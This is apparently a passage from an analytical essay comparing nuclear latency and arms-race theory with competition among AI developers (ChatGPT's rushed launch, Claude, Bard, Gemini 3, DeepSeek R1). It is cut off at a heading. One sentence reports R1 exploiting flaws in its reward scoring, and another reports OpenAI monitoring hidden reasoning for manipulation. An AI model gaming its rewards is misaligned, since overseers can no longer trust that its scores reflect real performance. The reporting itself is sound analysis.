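ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants.

Their basic method resembles a stock check in a warehouse. The operator of each plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. At the end of a period, inspectors check the records against their own measurements and work out whether anything is missing:

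material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400, ships 380 and ends with 1,018. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal because scales are imperfect and uranium sticks to pipes. Inspectors check whether two kilograms is more than these factors would explain. At an enrichment plant, they weigh the cylinders of uranium gas and also measure the share of uranium-235, because weight alone would not show whether the operator had enriched the material further than it declared. They use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits.

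This reassured each government because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. If Argentina had diverted enough uranium for a weapon, Brazilian inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing before Argentina could finish one. Brazil also had the strongest reason of any country to look carefully. It therefore did not have to build a weapon in case Argentina was secretly building one.

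Counting nuclear material also let each country keep some secrets. Brazil has long hidden parts of its centrifuges from inspectors to protect the design, which led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004 over a plant at Resende. Brazil and the IAEA settled it by agreeing that inspectors could check what went into and came out of the centrifuges without seeing them in full.

The accounts cover only material and plants that inspectors know about. They would not include a hidden plant supplied with undeclared uranium, nor would they include work on warhead design. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and has been negotiating special procedures for its fuel, which inspectors cannot easily check while it is inside a reactor at sea.

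Inspections also came at the end of the process. By 1991 the dam dispute had been settled for 12 years, both military governments had gone, and neither country had a nuclear-armed enemy nearby. ABACC made the existing trust harder to reverse, but there is little reason to think it created it. India and Pakistan were still in conflict over Kashmir, and India also faced a threat from China. The South American case shows that two rivals can wind down a virtual arms race when their other disputes are already fading. It is much weaker evidence that inspections would have eased tensions in South Asia.

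### Could the ability to rebuild keep the peace?

Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment technology, so each could still respond if the other broke the agreement. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed a similar arrangement for the whole world, in which the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. A government considering an attack would hold back because its victim could rearm and retaliate, much as it does when facing a finished arsenal. With no weapons ready to fire, nobody could start a nuclear war by accident. Schell compared leaders in such a world to chess players who had learned to see checkmate four moves ahead instead of two.

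After the Cold War, supporters developed this into a proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals". The defence analyst Michael Mazarr, who edited a book about the proposal in 1997, thought it offered "enormous potential" for reducing nuclear danger. He conceded that the idea was still too undeveloped for anyone to make a final case for it.

Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, thought that giving up finished nuclear weapons would make the world more dangerous. He believed they kept the peace because an attacker could never be sure of escaping devastating retaliation. Without them, he argued, states would hurry to rearm in case another state rearmed first and exploited "its moment of superiority". Schelling made much the same argument about the urge to pre-empt in 2009. In 1962 he had already suggested that a government which expected its opponent to rearm might start a conventional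 war to prevent it. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, questioned whether leaders could be relied on to see as far ahead as Schell's chess players.

Schell's system would be stable only if both sides had early warning, needed about the same time to rebuild, and could not destroy each other's factories. A government would then gain little by starting to rebuild first. But if a lead of a few days were enough to destroy the other side's factories, Waltz and Schelling would probably be right.

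No group of nuclear powers has ever disarmed and kept the ability to rebuild, so there is no direct historical test of the argument. There are, however, many cases of latent states existing alongside armed ones. Fuhrmann, who has studied these cases most thoroughly, rejects both the view that latency works like an arsenal and the view that it is useless.

### Deterring without a bomb

Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways in which a state without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them.

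In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a bomb if others do something it dislikes. The Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them, and the Shah of Iran gave the region a similar warning in 1974. A state can also direct the threat at an ally. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, recounts how Spain, which was not yet in NATO, showed Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Spain was implying that the United States should do more to protect it.

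In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a weapon during a war and then use it. Japan is an example, although it makes no explicit threats. US defence intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year, so an enemy planning a long war would have to take into account the possibility of a Japanese bomb.

Deterrence by doubt depends on rivals being unsure whether a state already has a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build one device by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against Iraq, worried that it might already have one. This doubt did not deter the coalition, which attacked and won by the end of February 1991.

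All these threats share three weaknesses. Punishment comes late, which gives an attacker time to win the war or destroy the nuclear plants first. Building a bomb is expensive and invites sanctions, so rivals may not believe that a state would do it over a minor dispute. Preparing to build one can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

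On Fuhrmann's account, latency is therefore most useful to a state that has a known enrichment or reprocessing programme, has a vital interest at stake, and can persuade others that it will not build a bomb if they leave it alone. Fuhrmann calls such a programme restrained. In an unrestrained programme, the leadership has decided to build the bomb, has made it a high national priority with broad support at home, and does not intend to change course. The Manhattan Project and Iraq's programme in the 1980s were both unrestrained.

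A state that threatens to build a bomb if attacked needs to show restraint, because the threat influences a rival only if the rival expects no bomb otherwise. A rival that believes the bomb is coming anyway gains nothing by holding back and has a reason to attack soon or build its own. But a state that convincingly promises not to build a bomb gives up the advantage of keeping others unsure whether it already has one.

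Scholars disagree about how close to a bomb a state should get. Fuhrmann thinks that closer is generally better, because a state that could build a bomb sooner makes a more credible threat. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that a state bargains best when it has just acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology, because each later step strengthens its threat but makes its promise of restraint harder to believe. Volpe's examples include Japan, which used the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s to press the United States to return Okinawa. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, since Volpe studies states trying to extract concessions and Fuhrmann mainly considers states trying to prevent attacks. A state seeking concessions has to make a more convincing promise of restraint in return.

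### What the voting records show

To test the theory, Fuhrmann and several collaborators compiled a list of enrichment and reprocessing plants, from small laboratories to commercial factories. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries, one more country than Whitlark and Mehta counted. According to a review of the book by the Norwegian researcher Lodgaard, 13 of these countries reached only partial latency, meaning they could produce only laboratory quantities of material. Another ten could make enough material for at least one bomb but did not build one, and the remaining ten built weapons.

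One of Fuhrmann's tests asks whether rivals become friendlier or more hostile when one of them becomes latent. It covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measures how similarly they voted at the United Nations. Comparing latent states with all others would be misleading, because states that build enrichment plants differ from the rest in wealth, alliances and much else. Fuhrmann therefore uses matching and weighting, which select or give more weight to comparison pairs that resemble the pairs of interest. He then compares how the two groups changed over time, a method known as difference-in-differences:

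effect = change among pairs in which one state became latent − change among similar pairs in which neither did

For example, suppose a pair's voting similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.56 after one state became latent, while the score of similar pairs rose from 0.50 to 0.52. The estimated effect would be 0.04, because the other 0.02 of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

When a state with a restrained programme became latent, its voting alignment with its rival improved by 8 to 12 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least six years. When the programme was unrestrained, alignment worsened by 10 to 32 per cent. Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and that those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. He finds that unrestrained programmes deter less reliably and carry a significant risk of preventive attack.

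The difference between restrained and unrestrained programmes is striking, but it is hard to be sure that restraint caused it. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if no state had become latent, but states do not choose restraint at random. A government may restrain its programme because relations with its rival are already improving, as happened with Argentina and Brazil, and those better relations would also affect its votes. A government that expects war is more likely to race for a bomb and to vote against its enemy.

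The measurements are also imperfect. Fuhrmann classified programmes by what each state was doing, but the theory depends on what rivals believed. He acknowledges that officials within a single government often disagree about what a rival is doing, as Israeli officials have about Iran. He regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. UN votes are also only an indirect measure of security policy. Two countries' votes can converge because the rival became more accommodating, because the latent state did, or because both changed governments.

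If latency alone frightened rivals, relations should have worsened after both kinds of programme, and they did not. The results fit the idea that perceived intentions matter at least as much as capability, but they do not show how much of the improvement the enrichment plants themselves caused.

### Do latent programmes make rivals arm?

Fuhrmann reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter on arms races. Latent states with restrained programmes tend to deter their rivals from building nuclear weapons, while unrestrained programmes lead to arms racing. Only deterrence by proliferation, the threat to build a bomb if the rival does, can work here. That threat is credible, whereas a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country merely for building a bomb is not. It must also come with a believable promise to stay unarmed if the rival does.

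Such threats can fail. Nasser's warning did not stop Israel, which had probably assembled its first bomb by 1967. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, even though the test was likely to make South Korea want one, because the North was more worried about the United States. Reassurance from a neighbour does little to dissuade a government that is arming against a different country.

The evidence on this point is thin because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can greatly change any statistical result. The doubts about why some governments chose restraint also apply here. The finding also covers only whether a rival goes on to build a bomb. A restrained state may still prompt its neighbour to build an enrichment plant, which can start a virtual arms race even if neither state builds a weapon.

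Such a race would usually be slow. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges, seven succeeded, and they took an average of ten years to build a demonstration plant and 15 to build a large one. Iran needed 21 years to reach that stage. A government alarmed by a neighbour's plant cannot match it within one crisis, which leaves plenty of time for relations to improve or an ally to intervene.

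### Nuclear dominoes

Governments have long worried that if one state builds a nuclear bomb, its neighbours will too. If a finished bomb rarely has this effect, a latent capability should be even less likely to lead a neighbour to build one.

Most research suggests that one state's bomb seldom leads others to build their own. The political scientist Philipp Bleek titled his 2010 dissertation *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation? Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*. William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova reached a similar view in *Divining Nuclear Intentions* (2008), an essay on two studies of why states seek or reject the bomb. One study stressed leaders' ideas about their nation, and the other stressed the economic interests of ruling coalitions. Neither study gave much support to the idea of an automatic chain reaction. Some states also chose not to build a bomb when they could have.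 In 1958 the CIA named France, Canada and Sweden as the only non-nuclear countries that could have a bomb within five years, and only France built one.

Nicholas Miller disputes this reading in *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014). He found that China's first test in 1964 prompted more reactions among other states than sceptics had recognised. American officials feared that these reactions would spread, so the United States worked harder to stop them. On this view, American efforts are part of the reason nuclear weapons did not spread further.

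Both sides can be right about the record and still disagree about what it implies. The number of nuclear states grew slowly while a superpower protected its allies and threatened to withdraw that protection from those that sought a bomb. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn that the whole security relationship was at stake. Ford argues that such pressure is harder to apply now, because alliances are looser and Russia and China no longer reliably help prevent proliferation. If Miller is right, the slow spread of nuclear weapons in the past century may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

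### The Gulf and East Asia after the strikes on Iran

Iran was the leading example of latent deterrence until the attacks of June 2025. Ford thought in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a bomb had deterred President Biden to some degree and contributed to his opposition to an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites. Fuhrmann was less confident in April 2025. He noted that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a weapon, a belief that encouraged calls for an attack.

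The June strikes fit Fuhrmann's theory fairly well, because Iran had advanced technology but had failed to convince its enemies of its restraint. Shortly before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran curtailed inspections, and by November 2025 the agency could no longer verify where that uranium was. In Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, each government gained a better count of the other's material over time.

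The attacks set back the programme that had most worried Iran's neighbours, which reduces their need to match it. They also showed that a state close to a bomb may be attacked before it can finish one. Other governments could take this as a reason to stay well away from the threshold, or to cross it quickly and in secret.

Saudi Arabia has made the plainest threats to build a bomb, though it has the least technology for doing so. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible, and he repeated this in 2023. This is deterrence by proliferation, but Saudi Arabia has no known enrichment or reprocessing plant and would probably need many years to build one unaided. Its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom intended to enrich uranium. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, though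 neither government has clearly said whether the agreement covers Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Two months later Saudi Arabia and the United States announced that they had finished negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. The terms on enrichment matter most for Saudi Arabia's future latency, since power reactors alone would not bring it very close to a bomb.

South Korea has a much larger nuclear industry, and polls regularly find that most of its people would support having nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann described its enrichment and reprocessing work in 2025 as limited to the laboratory and unable to make enough material for a bomb. Its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both activities. In November 2025, however, the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korea's plan to build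 nuclear-powered submarines. If these plans go ahead, South Korea will gain considerably more latent capability with American help. Its official policy is still not to have nuclear weapons. The threat it faces is North Korea's existing arsenal, so its interest in the technology is not a reaction to Iran.

Japan is the closest of the three to a bomb and has changed its nuclear capability the least. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The eight to nine tonnes kept in Japan are around a thousand times what the IAEA considers enough for a first weapon. American officials have used this latency in diplomacy. As vice-president, Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

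Japanese politics has become less settled on nuclear weapons. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have them, and the government responded by reaffirming its long-standing policy against them. Fuhrmann thinks Japan is well placed to deter China and North Korea because it has large nuclear facilities and a reputation for restraint. Its influence over the United States is less certain. Threatening to build a bomb would not put pressure on a US government that welcomed the idea, and President Trump has at times endorsed it.

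## Claude, ChatGPT and Bard, 2022 to 2023: similar chatbots held by three developers

In the autumn of 2022 three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each had a chatbot that could converse fluently on almost any subject, but none had released it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November after a two-week rush, which several people familiar with the decision attribute partly to fear of a competitor. Anthropic and Google launched theirs the following March. For most of 2022 the three developers were in roughly the same position as India and Pakistan in the late 1980s, because each had something it could finish quickly, though the developers stayed in that position for months rather than a decade.

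### What each company held

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to compare answers, then trained the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the initial training, so a company with a good language model can turn it into a chatbot fairly quickly.

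Google showed its chatbot, LaMDA, at a conference in May 2021. LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, wrongly claimed that it was sentient. That December, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz wrote that Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, and that Google's researchers had developed ChatGPT's core technology.

Anthropic was a start-up founded by researchers who had left OpenAI around the end of 2020. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It had not announced Claude, but it had published research that April on training an assistant with human feedback, so specialists at other companies could see that it had the skills to build a chatbot.

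Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, software developers could already pay to build versions of GPT-3.5 into their own programs. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike says that the same basic models had been available in this way for almost a year. Most people lacked a convenient way to talk to them. OpenAI also had a more powerful internal model, GPT-4, which it had been testing for months and planned to release in early 2023.

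OpenAI was also working on chat products. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter described these projects to Reuters, whose account ran in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). They said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

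### Why Google and Anthropic waited

Google had commercial reasons to hold LaMDA back. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement beside it. Chatbots also confidently state falsehoods and can produce abusive or prejudiced text. Grant and Metz observed that this could damage a brand Google had spent decades building, whereas a newer company might accept some complaints in exchange for growth.

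Anthropic says that it chose to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, four years before it withheld a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos. It began to deploy Claude once the chatbot's lead over publicly available systems had narrowed. In an essay describing these decisions, Anthropic also says that it generally does not publish its work on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress across the field. The essay warns that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems.

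This explanation is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, published on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude. Anthropic did lose publicity and probably investment by waiting, which makes the account more believable. Later that year Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that treated the delay as a costly signal, an action that shows a company's commitment because the company gives something up to take it.

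But a signal works only if the rival receives it. In Fuhrmann's theory of nuclear latency, a rival is reassured when it believes the owner of a latent capability will hold back. Anthropic made no public promise in 2022 to keep Claude off the market, so anyone at OpenAI who heard about the chatbot had to guess what Anthropic planned to do with it.

### The decision to launch ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported the order in a February 2023 column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces. The order confused some staff, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4. Roose's informants said that some executives feared rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and that they thought feedback on an older model would help them improve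 the new one. ChatGPT came out 13 days after the order.

Roose did not name the executives' rivals, but the people who spoke to Reuters more than three years later named Anthropic. They said that rumours of its chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to prepare a competing product as fast as possible. One of them recalled that staff "all of a sudden" had a fortnight to release it.

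If both this account and Anthropic's are accurate, OpenAI hurried to launch before Anthropic, which was deliberately delaying its own release. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's scientists raced against Germany, which was not racing them. But Germany never had a working reactor, whereas Claude existed and Anthropic could have released it fairly soon, so OpenAI seems to have misjudged only Anthropic's intention.

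### How strong the evidence is

Roose's column appeared about ten weeks after the launch, when memories were fresh, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. The Reuters account is more specific but came much later, during a bitter public feud between the two companies. Both rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people, so the two reports support each other less than they would if their sources were clearly separate.

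OpenAI (2022) gave a different explanation in its launch announcement, saying it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Staff members who spoke to Heaven in early 2023 likewise called ChatGPT a "research preview". Schulman said OpenAI had been testing earlier versions with outside users for a few months and that a company could not wait until its system was perfect.

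Two employees, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, gave a fuller version in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, especially after Meta withdrew its own system, Galactica, that month because it invented research. They said Schulman cast the deciding vote. He and Altman believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

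Another explanation does not involve Anthropic. A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on more specialised tools, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. By then Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August, was also drawing attention to AI.

These accounts agree that OpenAI made its decision in November, and none of them rules out fear of a rival. The wish for feedback does not explain the timing well, because OpenAI could have wanted feedback at any point in the year. Rumours about Anthropic would explain why it acted in that fortnight, but so would the failure of the specialised tools, if that became clear at the same time. Fear of a rival launch therefore likely affected the date, but the evidence is not good enough to say that OpenAI would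 otherwise have waited until March.

OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to be a great commercial success. Most respondents to an internal employee poll guessed that it would have between 10,000 and 50,000 users, according to The Verge. ChatGPT was free and carried no advertising. The executives who worried about rivals were probably thinking more about their reputation and the reception of GPT-4 than about immediate sales.

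### What the hurry changed

If OpenAI would otherwise have released its chatbot in March 2023, it brought the release forward by about three and a half months. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving holiday. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed but that nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team therefore spent most of the final two weeks on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

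Accounts conflict on how thorough this testing was. Leike recalled that "everybody at OpenAI" tried to break the chatbot, and that outside groups did the same. But The Atlantic reported in 2023 that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise ChatGPT had launched (quoted in Willison 2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the company had not seen the chatbot as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in public use. This argument was reasonable for the model itself, but it did not account for how many more people would use the chatbot and how hard they would try to defeat its safeguards.

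The directors responsible for OpenAI's mission had no say in the decision to launch ChatGPT. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that they had learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Their testimony does not establish why Altman hurried.

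Fear of a rival seems to have sped up the release of a product built on older technology, but there is little sign that it sped up the development of GPT-4, the more powerful model that followed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the period it had planned before the rush began.

### Google's code red and the launches of early 2023

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The main launches that followed were close together:

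- **December 2022:** Google's management declared a "code red", the company's term for an emergency that takes priority over other work.
- **6 February 2023:** Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a version of LaMDA, and gave it to a small group of testers.
- **7 February:** Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. It later confirmed that this ran on GPT-4.
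- **14 March:** Anthropic launched Claude, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 the same day.
- **21 March:** Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reorganised the work of numerous groups. The company moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other teams to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back for emergency meetings. Ars Technica's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* reports that Google hoped to reveal more than 20 new products, along with a chatbot version of its search engine.

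Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* says the launch accidentally started an arms race. This fairly describes Google's reaction, which was to a product already in use. Google had not reacted this way to the underlying technology, which it could have examined at any time by paying for access to OpenAI's models. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from those earlier models on standard tests of ability. The new fact in December 2022 was that huge numbers of people enjoyed using a chatbot and might come to prefer it to a search engine.

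Google could respond to ChatGPT so quickly because it already had LaMDA. The company took 68 days from ChatGPT's release to announce Bard and 111 days to open it to the public. A developer without a language model could hardly have done this, just as Pakistan's quick reply to India's 1998 tests depended on earlier preparation. In both cases, a rival's open demonstration prompted the other side to make public a capability it had held in reserve.

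The effect on Google's safety work is less clear. Moving Trust and Safety staff to product development could have weakened the checks on other products, or it could have put experienced reviewers on the new ones. Bard's first public showing was careless. An advertisement included a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press reported the error. Agarwal said soon afterwards that a single factual error mattered much more in a search engine than in a playful chatbot.

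ChatGPT also removed part of Anthropic's stated reason for holding Claude back. Anthropic had not wanted to release a system far ahead of the public state of the art, and OpenAI had now raised that level. This kind of restraint lasts only as long as other developers also hold back. OpenAI acted on its fear that Anthropic would launch a chatbot, which made it easier for Anthropic to launch one.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

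Three years later the roles reversed. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a code red of his own. Goldman (2025) noted the parallel in Fortune and named Anthropic and Meta among the other competitors pressing OpenAI.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's memo called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo, 23 days after Gemini 3 and less than a month after OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.1.

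A company cannot normally plan, train and test a leading model in 23 days, and OpenAI did not claim to have done so. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for "many months". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) adds that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished the model but not released it when Altman declared the code red in his memo. OpenAI could therefore respond by choosing when to release it.

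It is less certain that OpenAI moved the date. Press reports in early December said that it had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had brought the launch forward to 9 December because of competition. Simo said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because even if the press reports were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most about three weeks. A change of that size would not be new, since Altman had also promised to bring some releases forward after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

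The code red had a clearer effect on staff and computing power. The Standard reported that OpenAI paused less central projects and redirected teams to speed up development, and Simo confirmed that ChatGPT had received more resources. She also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. No published evidence shows that OpenAI shortened the safety testing of GPT-5.2, but outsiders can rely only on the company's own account.

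Altman appears to have overestimated the danger from Gemini 3. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025), by the time GPT-5.2 came out he thought Gemini 3 had harmed ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January. Intelligence agencies have often overestimated nuclear programmes that were hidden, whereas Gemini 3 was on open sale. Altman could measure how good it was, but he could not measure in advance how many customers would leave because of it.

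### Is commercial rivalry enough?

Ordinary competition for users explains both code reds well. Google faced a threat to its search advertising, and OpenAI faced one to its best-known product. Latent capability helped both companies respond faster but did not prompt the responses. OpenAI also had a problem with ChatGPT itself. Big improvements to the underlying model had once produced a surge in use, but Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI’s Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some staff noticed a worrying change in how users responded to such improvements. That gave OpenAI good reason to concentrate on ChatGPT, whatever unreleased technology its competitors had.

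The launch of ChatGPT is harder to explain in this way. If Roose's and Reuters' informants are right, OpenAI hurried because of Claude, which no customer could yet use. A firm that responded only to public launches and changes in demand would have kept to its schedule. OpenAI's motive may have been ordinary, since a company in any industry might hurry on hearing that a competitor was about to release something similar. The episode still fits the description of pre-emptive racing, even if nobody at OpenAI thought that Claude was dangerous or that coming second would be a catastrophe.

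OpenAI and Anthropic have since competed over the timing of their share sales, which had nothing to do with AI capability. In 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each wanted to go first so that it could shape how investors valued the industry. The Daily Sabah version of the Reuters report says that executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans. Altman clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. The companies' suspicion of each other is enough to explain why an unreleased product would make them hurry, without any special theory of AI.

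A rival's capability was also not enough by itself to cause alarm. OpenAI had known about LaMDA since 2021, and Google was far larger than Anthropic, yet there is no good evidence that LaMDA made OpenAI rush to release a chatbot. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had nothing comparable ready until 2022. Google had also consistently signalled that it would move slowly, while the rumours about Anthropic suggested a launch might be close.

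## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, 2024 to 2025: how fast a new capability was matched

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published its method and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The replication lag is the time between one developer showing a capability and another matching it. It largely determines how long a developer can expect to stay ahead, and therefore how much it can gain by racing.

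### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

People had known for years that a chatbot often solves harder problems if the user asks it to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to break hard problems into simpler steps, correct its mistakes and try a different approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

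On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI published o1's scores in September but at first released only o1-preview, which solved 45 per cent. It released the full model in December, so rivals knew what o1 could do almost three months before customers could use it.

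OpenAI did not disclose o1's learning algorithm, training problems or size. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead. It said that it might want to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, and that it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited "competitive advantage". However, the announcement included several full examples of o1-preview's reasoning. From the announcement, a rival could learn that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it used and what the resulting reasoning looked like.

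### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model the company had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. They gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The program also gave an equally weighted formatting reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.

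The learning algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Leaving the formatting reward aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers and less like the wrong ones, without anyone having to write out a solution for it to imitate.

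During this training R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its work, although nobody had shown it how. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make a usable product, the team went back to the base model and trained R1 in four steps:

1. They collected thousands of correct R1-Zero solutions, rewrote them in a readable, conversational style and trained the base model to imitate them.
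2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the whole collection.
4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by other models. They used these judgements only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model began to exploit flaws in the scoring if they continued for longer.

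R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but knew fewer facts:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 16.0% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
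| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Those scores are for a version dated 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1 came out. The 130-day lag is counted from OpenAI's first public demonstration, which is the better starting point for measuring how quickly rivals can respond to news. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after that demonstration.

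### What R1 cost

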